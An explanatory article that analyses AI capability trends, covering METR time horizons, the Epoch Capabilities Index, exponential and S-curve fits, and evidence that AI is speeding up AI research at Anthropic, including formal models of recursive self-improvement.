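GPT-3 had a horizon of about nine seconds in 2020, GPT-4 about four minutes in 2023, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet about an hour in February 2025. When METR first published the trend in March 2025, the horizon of the leading models was doubling about every seven months.

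In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* added 73 tasks to the task set, dropped 15 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

Some of the drop in doubling time from seven months to 3.6 may come from a change in the tasks rather than from faster progress. In its January revision, METR fitted trends to both the old and the new tasks, which helps separate the two effects.

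| Task set | Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old, 170 tasks | Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6× |
| Old, 170 tasks | Since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6× |
| Old, 170 tasks | Since 2024 | 109 days | 10× |
| New, 228 tasks | Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× |
| New, 228 tasks | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17× |

On the old tasks alone, the doubling time falls from 196 days to 109 when the fit leaves out models from before 2024, which means growth is 1.8 times as fast. Switching to the new tasks while keeping the period the same makes growth only about 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. The switch made the trend steeper because it lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. Most of the acceleration therefore came from the models rather than the change of tasks, although the fits since 2024 use few models and METR gives no margin of error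 for those fits.

For a time, the horizon bent upward on a logarithmic axis, meaning it grew faster than exponentially. It is much less clear that the bend continued into 2026. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is longer than the 89 days in the January revision and almost the same as the 109 days on the old tasks.

Horizons from different task sets don't combine well into a single trend either. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. An increase from 12 hours then to 27 hours in November would imply a doubling time of nearly eight months. But Cotra gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, which is wide because the model could already do nearly all of the tasks.

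By June, METR's tasks were too easy to measure the best models. METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. Longer tasks are expensive to build. Two attempts by specialists at each of 50 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours. In the January set, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

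Errors in the human times affect the horizons much more than the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with uncertain human times and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. An error as large as the usual difference between one person and another shifts the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raises them by 28 to 47%. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, every point on a logarithmic chart moves by the same distance and the slope doesn't change. But if METR had given the harder tasks to better engineers, long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

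### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the relationship between length and difficulty without this assumption, using the results of 26 models. The relationship was close to a straight line for very short and very long tasks, but tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for the models. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

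The models of 2023 and 2024 were in that range. If we use the more accurate curve, a small gain in ability raises a model's horizon from a few minutes to half an hour, and part of the steep rise reflects the choice of tasks.

METR's published chart largely avoids this problem, somewhat by accident, because a straight line through all the tasks averaged out the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian plotted each model's ability, α, without converting it to minutes, and when they rescaled the axis, the points almost coincided with METR's. The chart may therefore be better evidence about the growth of ability than about the hours on its axis. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

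### How the ECI puts many tests on one scale

The ECI does without human times. Each benchmark covers only a narrow range of ability, so Epoch AI joins many of them together with a formula much like METR's. A model's expected score on a test is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the test and a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values of θ, a and b that best fit all the known scores at once. Not every model has to take every test. If an old model and a newer one share one test, and the newer one and the latest share another, the fit can place all three on the same scale. Examiners use the same approach, item response theory, to compare students who sat different papers.

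Suppose that a test has a difficulty of 140 and an a of 0.1. A model with an ability of 130 scores 27%, one at 140 scores 50%, one at 150 scores 73%, one at 160 scores 88% and one at 170 scores 95%. Each step is ten points on the index, but the last one adds only seven percentage points to the score. Judged by this test alone, progress would seem to be levelling off. The index corrects for this as long as harder tests are available.

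The units are arbitrary: Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

### The break in 2024

In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI compared periods instead of kinds of model and found that growth sped up in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. It also found that the growth of METR's horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024.

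Training compute grew about fivefold a year both before and after 2024, so the speedup in AI capabilities must have another cause. The usual explanation is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens the steps that led to right answers.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the break more carefully on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics tests and an index from WeirdML V2, a coding test. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a fixed date. They fitted each curve to the earlier AI models only and checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added another AI model and repeated this.

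A single straight line predicted three of the four measures poorly. Overall, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning line started higher and was two to three times as steep. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the data show that progress sped up but not whether it is still speeding up. The rise could also be the early part of an S-curve.

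WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and doesn't let them use outside tools, and recent training has not concentrated on this kind of task. However, its data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so it could easily miss a change in the trend.

The choice of starting date also matters, because progress was unusually slow in 2023 and early 2024. In Epoch AI's scores, the best score rose 17 points in 15 months, from 109 in December 2021 (Google's GLaM) to 126 in March 2023 (GPT-4). It rose only 4 points in the next 15 months, then 20 in the 14 months after that. METR's horizons show the same pause. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, released a year later, both had horizons of about four minutes. The 2021 scores are very uncertain (GLaM's interval is 89 to 116), but they suggest that part of the 2024 break was the end of a lull. Epoch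 AI's comparison of curves uses almost no data from before 2023, so it would not detect this.

Even if the break is entirely real, the curves do not show what caused it. Within a few months of each other, models began to write out their reasoning, developers put more effort into reinforcement learning, and they used more computing for each answer. Two of these three changes can cost a great deal of money, so the break does not settle Franco and colleagues' question about kind and budget.

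### Why points rise in a line and hours rise exponentially

The table compares the two scales using four models that appear in both records. The last column shows GPT-4's horizon doubled for every four points gained on the ECI.

| Model | Released | ECI | Measured horizon | Four points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 3.5 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 141.8 | 60 minutes | 52 minutes |
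| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 121 minutes | 130 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 214 minutes | 217 minutes |

The match is close because both methods use ability in the same kind of logistic formula. In METR's version, log₂ h = α/β, so the horizon is a power of 2 with ability in the exponent, and adding a fixed amount to ability multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor. At 14 points a year and four points per doubling, the horizon doubles 3.5 times a year, or once every 3.4 months, compared with METR's November estimate of 3.6 months.

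No scale of AI ability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, contrasts this with a thermometer, on which one more degree always means the same amount of extra heat. So neither the steady climb on the ECI nor the explosive growth in hours is the true shape of progress. A claim that AI is "improving exponentially" depends on the choice of scale, but a sudden change of slope at about the same date on several scales is harder to attribute to that choice.

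### What a 50% success rate means

The chart's horizons are the task lengths at which models succeed half the time, and few employers would want a worker who fails that often. Yet Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people often share the chart as a sign that AI may soon replace a large part of the world's knowledge workers. The model in the worked example has a horizon of 64 minutes at 50% success, but this falls to 16 minutes at 80%, 7 minutes at 90% and about 40 seconds at 99%. GPT-4's horizon falls from four minutes at 50% to 37 seconds at 80%.

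This objection is right about how useful a model is on a given day, but it does little damage to the trend. If β is the same for every model, the horizon at 80% is always the same fraction of the horizon at 50%:

h₈₀ = h₅₀ · 2^(−1.39/β)

If β is 0.7 for every model, the 80% time horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. The two trends are then parallel lines on a logarithmic axis, and a user who needs 80% reliability on tasks of a given length waits a fixed number of months longer than one who accepts 50%. METR's main method fits a separate β for each model, so the fraction can vary. Nguyen and Fithian found that a single shared β predicted results on unseen tasks better by 11 of their 12 measures.

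At its horizon, where its success rate is 50%, a model seems to solve some tasks almost every time and others almost never. When the same model repeated the same task, its attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if they had been independent. Retrying therefore helps less than it would if every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success. In that case, a user who could check the answers would get at least one success in five attempts 97% of the time. But people who learn which tasks a model can do can rely on it for those tasks more than the 50% implies.

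### Software tasks and ordinary work

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected in *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025) that a trend in software tasks need not hold for other kinds of thinking. Later work supports them by showing that METR's method can fail on other tasks. When METR applied it to questions about videos, the time people needed was a poor predictor of whether a model would succeed, and Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study that found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. The method can't estimate a horizon if human time doesn't predict success. A horizon of 27 hours therefore applies only to software and similar technical work, not to law or management.

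Software tasks also suit the models because a computer can check the answers. Reinforcement learning depends on such checks, so developers can train models most effectively on the kind of task that METR measures. Three of the measures in which Epoch AI found an acceleration have the same bias towards programming and mathematics.

Work that passes an automatic check may also fall short of what the job requires. In one study summarised in METR's *Notes*, people who maintain software projects reviewed code that recent AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems. They would have rejected roughly half of the code that had passed its tests.

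In his comparison with work inside OpenAI and Google, Naam found a gap in level of a factor of 33 to 41. A constant gap would not affect the growth rate, but he reports that the gap widened between June and October 2026, because the length of the real tasks that OpenAI's models could handle grew much more slowly than the benchmarks implied. If that continues, exponential growth on METR's tasks will overstate the growth in useful work as well as its level. But four months is a short period, and some of the gap may come from Naam's method, because he compared the companies' figures with horizons he had extrapolated from ECI scores, not with ones that METR had measured.

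### Where models trail experts

METR's newest evaluation includes tasks that a computer program cannot grade. They test skills needed to automate AI research, the subject of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In one task, models had to design new tests for AI, and METR's researchers judged the designs. The researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

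Epoch AI got a similar result when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks that Epoch's staff do. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of the ECI, yet Fable averaged 82% of that standard and Astra 65%, so a single index evidently doesn't measure everything that matters at work. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and overlook the most important findings. METR had noticed a related weakness in Claude Mythos 5, which made poor choices about what to measure and which information to put first on an open-ended research task.

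These findings describe ability at one moment, and ability can be low but growing fast. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. That is progress, but two ratings are too few to show a curve or calculate a doubling time. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long been sceptical of claims about rapid AI progress, told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

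Good evidence supports an upward bend for work that a computer can check. There is also evidence that AI has improved at work that depends on judgement, but no one has measured whether that improvement bends upward.

### Mathematics and productivity

Two kinds of evidence from outside such tests could also show a bend, but both are hard to interpret. One is the number of open problems in mathematics that AI solves. Suppose mathematicians had been solving two famous problems a year and had 100 left on their list, and AI then solved 30 of them in six months. The rate would have risen 30-fold, and the record would bend upward on any axis. But this could happen without mathematical ability rising 30-fold, or even improving faster than before. If many famous problems are about equally hard for a machine, a model that improves steadily will fail at nearly all of them for years and then solve many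 within a few months, just as the success rate on a single test rises sharply in the middle of a logistic curve. The burst also couldn't last, because at the same rate AI would solve the other 70 problems in 14 months. Mathematics is also a favourable case, because a proof can be checked and needs no customers, factories or permits.

The other kind of evidence is productivity. Output per hour in US businesses outside farming has grown by about 2.1% a year on average since 1947, enough to double every 33 years. If AI were transforming paid work, growth should rise well above that rate.

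Productivity statistics respond slowly to a new technology and leave out much of what AI produces, such as a proof of a famous conjecture or a better answer from a free chatbot. But a large enough change in paid work would show up in them. If, within a year, AI doubled the speed of tasks that take up a tenth of all working hours, the same output would take 5% fewer hours, and output per hour would rise by about 5.3%. That is two and a half times the long-run average annual growth from all causes.

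## Can the data tell exponential growth from an S-curve?

Far below its ceiling, an S-curve grows almost exactly like an exponential. Let M be the ceiling, x the S-curve and y the exponential that matches its early part. The formula for the S-curve then becomes

1/x = 1/y + 1/M

While y is small compared with M, the last term hardly matters, so x is nearly equal to y. When the S-curve reaches a share f of its ceiling, the exponential is 1/(1 − f) times as high as the S-curve. This ratio is 1.11 at a tenth of the ceiling, 1.33 at a quarter and 2 at the inflection point.

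The table applies this to time horizons, comparing one exponential with two S-curves whose ceilings differ by a factor of 100.

| Exponential | S-curve, ceiling 100 hours | S-curve, ceiling 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.99 hours | 1.00 hours |
| 5 hours | 4.8 hours | 5.0 hours |
| 25 hours | 20 hours | 24.9 hours |
| 125 hours | 56 hours | 123 hours |
| 625 hours | 86 hours | 588 hours |

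If the exponential doubles every 3.6 months, each row comes about eight months after the one above it. At five hours the two S-curves are only 5% apart, and the measurement error is much larger than that. In January 2026 METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, or 5.3 hours, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes. In a note METR (2026) published that month, one of the main contributors to the original time-horizon study complained that many people overstate the precision of these figures.

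METR does not fit S-curves to its data, partly because small differences in the data can lead to "wildly different asymptotes" when only the left side of the curve is available. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR posts new measurements, gives this reason and adds that METR has seen no sign of a slowdown.

An online reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four curves to the same data, one of which levels off. All four fitted equally well, but their forecasts differed. With steady exponential growth, the horizon reaches 125 years of human work between June 2031 and October 2033. With one of the accelerating curves, it gets there between July 2028 and March 2032.

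### An inflection point in June 2025?

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) of the University of Pennsylvania fitted an S-curve to METR's data and found that growth had already begun to slow. They used the 15 models that METR counted as state of the art at release, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and put the inflection point at 6 June 2025. They say METR's original study also tried an S-curve, but one with an inflection point far in the future.

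They measured each curve's fit by its mean squared error, which is the average over the models of the squared difference between the predicted and measured horizons. The error was 27 for the S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential. With horizons in minutes, the square roots give typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes.

The S-curve's advantage depends on measuring errors in minutes. GPT-2 had a horizon of about two seconds, and Codex-Max had one of 173 minutes. A curve that predicts twice the true value for GPT-2 is off by two seconds, which adds 0.001 to the sum of squared errors. The same mistake for Codex-Max adds about 30,000. Predicting a horizon of zero for all six models released before June 2024 would add less to the sum than a 10% error on Codex-Max.

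METR fitted its exponential on a logarithmic scale, where predicting twice the true value counts as the same size of error for every AI model. The comparison in minutes therefore measures the exponential's errors on a scale it wasn't fitted to. An S-curve also has three adjustable numbers, one more than an exponential.

Five models from 2025 largely determine the fitted S-curve. Their horizons were 56, 94, 109, 138 and 173 minutes, a nearly straight-line rise of about 13 minutes a month. The middle of an S-curve is also nearly straight, so the fit places its middle there. But the horizon also tripled in the 268 days between the first and last of these models. That is one doubling every 165 days, the same rate that METR found for all models since 2023 on those tasks. Five points so close together aren't enough to distinguish an S-curve from exponential growth.

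Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They call the comparison of errors unfair because they fitted the curves in different ways, and they note that they tested each curve only on the data used to fit it. They consider continued exponential growth plausible and offer their own curve as an alternative that deserves equal attention. The version for the machine-learning conference ICML has a less cautious title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its abstract still puts the inflection point in the past and calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

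### The S-curve against the 2026 measurements

A symmetric S-curve levels off at twice its value at the inflection point. In June 2025, the longest time horizon was between 94 minutes (OpenAI's o3, released in April) and 109 minutes (xAI's Grok 4, released in July). An inflection point then, at about 100 minutes, would put the ceiling at about 200 minutes, or 3.3 hours.

| Model | Tasks | Horizon | Interval |
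|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Old set of 170 | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 21 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | New set of 228 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | New set of 228 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Best public models, November 2026 | Newer, harder tasks | Up to 27 hours | |

The paper's 15 models end with Codex-Max, although METR had added Claude Opus 4.5 to its page on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the paper's date. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, mocks the forecast because the next model was already above the curve. This is weak evidence against the forecast, because it is only one model and its interval extends down to 1.8 hours.

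Claude Opus 4.6 is stronger evidence, though METR had changed its tasks by then. The change raised o3's horizon by 29% and GPT-5's by 55%, so a ceiling of 200 minutes on the old tasks could be as high as 310 minutes, or 5.2 hours, on the new ones. The interval for Opus 4.6 starts just above that, at 5.3 hours. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported 27 hours on yet another set of tasks. That is more than five times the adjusted ceiling, and the change of tasks is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

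The later measurements therefore rule out this S-curve and its inflection point in June 2025. They also count against the exponential that Ge and colleagues were criticising, because its long-run growth rate was too slow, although the exponential shape held up. If the horizon had doubled every 196 days after Codex-Max, METR's rate for the whole period since 2019, it would have been about 10 hours in November 2026. Doubling every 109 days, METR's rate for models since 2024 on the old tasks, gives about 30 hours.

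None of this rules out a later ceiling. An S-curve that has reached a share f of its ceiling grows at only 1 − f times its original rate, so a small slowdown could in principle reveal where the ceiling is. METR's doubling time was 89 days in the January fit to models since 2024 and about 110 days in November. If both figures described the same curve, f would be

1 − 89/110 ≈ 0.19

and the ceiling would be 27/0.19, or about 140 hours. The inflection point would come about six months later. But with a November doubling time of 95 days the same calculation gives a ceiling of 430 hours, and with 130 days it gives 86 hours. The two figures also come from different tasks, so the apparent slowdown may not be real.

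### A product of S-curves

Ge and colleagues also propose a second model, which is more interesting than the first because it explains why growth might look exponential for years and then stop. It treats a model's horizon as the product of two technologies:

horizon = γ₁ · B · (1 + γ₂ · R)

B is the ability of the base model, which comes mostly from size and training data. R is the benefit of training a model to reason before it answers, and is zero for models without that training. B and R each follow an S-curve, and the constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. In the fitted version, B passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, about ten weeks after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and R was projected to pass its own on 6 June 2026.

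The two parts multiply because reasoning is of little use without a good base model but makes a good one much better. When one technology levels off, the next can keep the total rising. Suppose a new technology arrives every two years, and each follows its own S-curve and eventually multiplies the horizon by ten. The table shows the horizon as a multiple of its starting level, first if new technologies keep arriving and then if the third is the last.

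| Year | Technologies keep arriving | None after the third |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 14 | 14 |
| 4 | 137 | 137 |
| 5 | 561 | 549 |
| 6 | 1,370 | 957 |
| 7 | 5,610 | 998 |
| 8 | 13,700 | 1,000 |

The middle column grows tenfold every two years, which is a doubling every seven months. Its yearly growth alternates between about 2.4-fold and 4.1-fold, but this would be hard to notice in measurements as rough as METR's. The column is made up entirely of S-curves, yet its overall growth is close to exponential. In year 5 the two columns are only 2% apart, so even with perfect data up to that point, one could barely tell whether a fourth technology was coming.

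The paper's theorem covers a slightly different case, the product of several S-curves that all start growing at the beginning but level off at evenly spaced times. With three curves, the growth rate is three units at first, then two, then one, then zero. On a logarithmic axis this product bends downward long before the end, whereas METR's trend became steeper after 2024. The version with a new technology every two years avoids this early bend, because each technology adds almost nothing until it arrives. Exponential growth then depends on new breakthroughs, and Ge and colleagues leave specialists to judge whether to expect more.

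The fit errors are weak evidence of whether the two-part model is right. With S-curves for B and R, the error is 204, compared with 27 for the single S-curve. With exponentials for B and R, it is 2,875, over eight times the error of METR's plain exponential. The plain exponential is a special case of that model, in which reasoning adds nothing, so the more flexible model could fit worse only because Ge and colleagues fitted the two differently. They fitted the two-part models to predict which tasks each AI model solved, then measured the error in minutes.

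The two-part model's forecasts were almost the same as those of METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, so measurements before then could not distinguish them. After that, the two-part model predicts a plateau. It put R half-way to its ceiling in June 2026, so the total could at most roughly double from its June level, apart from any growth left in B. METR's long-run doubling time would put the June level at about 6 hours and the plateau at no more than about 12. Horizons of 27 hours in November suggest that this plateau is also too low, though the estimate is rough and the tasks had changed again.

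### Moore's law and the airspeed record

Computer hardware shows how long a series of technologies can sustain exponential growth. According to *From AGI to ASI*, computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, a total increase of roughly 37 billion-fold. Kurzweil's chart of calculators and computers starts earlier and covers five technologies, from electromechanical machines to integrated circuits. He argued that each technology followed its own S-curve and that a new technology took over as the old one leveled off.

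Aircraft also went through several technologies before their speed stopped rising. The first official airspeed record, in 1906, was 41 km/h. By 1976 the record was about 3,530 km/h, after engineers had moved from propellers to turbojets and then to engines that worked partly as ramjets. That is an 86-fold rise, or one doubling every 11 years. The record has not risen since, though at that rate it would now be about 85,000 km/h, twice the speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* attributes this to the limits of the last technology and to the fact that no one had reason to pay for a better one.

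A forecaster in 1976 could not have known from the speed record alone that no faster aircraft would follow. Engineers who knew what the engines could do, and economists who knew who might pay for new ones, would have had a better chance of predicting it. But people also predict plateaus too early. The same essay describes official energy outlooks that repeatedly forecast that solar installations would level off, while they continued to grow, and United Nations projections that repeatedly forecast that falling birth rates would stabilise.

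When nobody understands a process, the essay recommends Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. The essay dates the current AI trend from 2019, which made it seven years old in 2026. Under the simplest version of the rule, a trend that is t years old has an s/(t + s) chance of ending within s years, which gives this one a 22% chance (2/9) of ending within two years. The result depends heavily on the starting date. Counting from the first reasoning models in 2024 raises the chance to about 50%, and counting from the speed-up in training compute around 2010 lowers it to 11%. Lindy's law is a useful warning against assuming that a trend will end soon, but it provides no way to choose which trend to count.

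### Evidence that would separate the curves

Forecasts are the best test if the rival curves predict different things. In January 2026 Cotra forecast the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. Extending the old trend from Claude Opus 4.5's five hours gave her a little under 20 hours, and she raised that figure in case growth had sped up. The S-curve allowed 3.3 hours, or about 5 on the new tasks, so the two forecasts did not overlap. By March, after the result for Claude Opus 4.6, she thought her forecast was much too conservative. The November result of 27 hours was close to her median, although it came from harder tasks.

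Researchers should score such forecasts by ratios, so that predicting half the true value counts the same whether that value is 20 minutes or 20 hours. They should also fit each curve to the older models and test it on the newer ones, as Epoch AI did when it compared eight shapes. A curve with more adjustable parameters then scores better only if it predicts the newer models better.

Nguyen and Fithian stress that the time horizon is a statistical estimate, not a direct physical measurement like the transistor count in Moore's law. A logarithmic axis can't correct distortions in its scale. Tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI models, so a model that improves steadily will move through that range quickly and then appear to slow down, which could be mistaken for an inflection point.

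Measurements also become unreliable at the top of the scale when a test runs out of hard tasks. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The time horizons of the newest models are the least certain, even though they matter most for detecting a plateau.

Several independent measures would help more than further analyses of the same one. All of ErnestScribbler's checks on the doubling time, for instance, used METR's tasks and models. If a slowdown appeared at the same time on other tests and in ordinary work, it would be hard to attribute to one set of tasks.

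So far, estimated horizons are much shorter for real work inside companies than on benchmarks. Naam estimates from benchmark scores that the best models of 1 September 2026 had a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. He calculates that this is 133 times the horizon for real work at OpenAI and 177 times the horizon at Google, which makes those about 12 and 9 minutes. The slower growth he found in OpenAI's horizon could be an early plateau in useful work or steady exponential growth at a lower rate.

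## Is AI now speeding up its own development?

An S-curve ends up below the matching exponential, but growth could rise above the exponential if AI helps to build better AI. The 1955 Dartmouth proposal listed self-improvement among its seven topics, and the statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could then do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

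His argument shows that a feedback loop would exist but not how strong it would be. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, that successor designs one 5% better, and the gain keeps halving. The improvements would never stop, but no machine would be more than about 21% better than the first.

### Solomonoff's infinite growth

Ray Solomonoff, one of the three people who stayed at Dartmouth for the whole summer of 1956, wrote in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) that he expected self-improving AI to arrive between 1991 and 2045. *From AGI to ASI* credits him with the first discussion of AI self-improvement leading to hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity in a finite time.

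A simple version of the idea takes only a few lines. Let A be the quality of AI software and R the research effort that goes into improving it, with k a constant:

dA/dt = k · R · A

If a fixed number of people do the research, R stays the same and A grows exponentially. If AI does the research, and its output is proportional to its quality, then R equals A in suitable units:

dA/dt = k · A²

The growth rate is now k·A, so it rises as the software improves. Starting from A₀, the solution is

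A = A₀ / (1 − k·A₀·t)

This is a hyperbola that reaches infinity at t = 1/(k·A₀). If the software starts out improving at 50% a year, that date is two years away. The first doubling takes a year, the second six months and the third three months. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the formula has to fail before then.

### Returns to research effort

The simple version also assumes that each improvement is as easy to find as the last. Researchers usually find the easy ones first. Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI gives two examples in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026): removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data. Nobody can make the same discovery twice. A further term allows for this:

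dA/dt = k · R · A / A^β

The larger β is, the faster ideas get harder to find. When AI does the research, the growth rate becomes k·A^(1−β), so growth speeds up over time if β is below 1 and slows down if it is above 1. Economists often express this as the return to research, r = 1/β, which is the number of times software quality doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles.

The table shows how long successive doublings take for three values of r, when the first one takes 12 months.

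| Doubling | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Third | 6 months | 12 months | 48 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 12 months | 96 months |
| Fifth | 3 months | 12 months | 192 months |
| All five | 34 months | 5 years | 31 years |

With r = 2, progress accelerates until the formula gives infinity after 41 months. With r = 1, progress stays exponential. With r = 0.5, it slows to linear growth, even though AI is doing all the research and getting better at it.

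These figures are for a fixed number of people and computers, but both have been growing exponentially for years. If that growth continues and r is below 1, feedback raises the growth rate of software quality to a new steady level, 1/(1 − r) times what it would have been without feedback. With r = 0.5, a company could therefore double its pace and sustain it, even though the feedback is too weak to cause runaway growth.

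### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

AI companies have supplied most of the information about how much AI helps their research, as Chan and Huamani (2026) of the Associated Press point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In 2026 Anthropic let METR look at its internal data. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed figures on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

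The main published measure is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It includes models the company has not released. METR estimated that since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded overall that Anthropic is probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it used to, and that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

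METR guessed that AI is responsible for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated AI's contribution as a 1.7-fold speed-up (roughly 1 + 0.8 × 0.9) and brought their forecasts forward sharply.

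People still do the central work. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

### Twice as fast as when?

Published accounts differ on which earlier period METR compared with the past year. Chan and Huamani write that Anthropic is moving twice as fast as "a year ago". In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, gives the baseline as the previous twelve months. Bot Mutiny and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, both give a 19-month period, March 2024 to October 2025. The precise dates are more likely to be right, and the other two accounts look like loose summaries.

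The choice of baseline could affect the estimated speed-up. The pseudonymous writer dprkay (2026) reports in *dprkay's Shortform* that the recent trend on METR's chart is 29 points a year, so a 1.9-fold speed-up means the earlier trend must have been about 15. If the score had risen at 10 points a year for the first seven months of the baseline and at 18 for the next twelve, the average would still be about 15, but the speed-up would be only 1.6-fold compared with the last twelve months of the baseline.

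This is only an illustration, since the monthly figures are not public, but METR says one reason the true acceleration could be smaller is that the baseline was unusually slow. A baseline that begins in March 2024 may include the end of the industry's earlier lull.

The dates matter for Anthropic's safety policy too. As Cotra describes it, the policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research, if AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR agreed in a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

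### From twofold progress to tenfold researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of overall progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that, because progress also depends on things other than their work. Cotra estimates the researchers' speedup in three steps.

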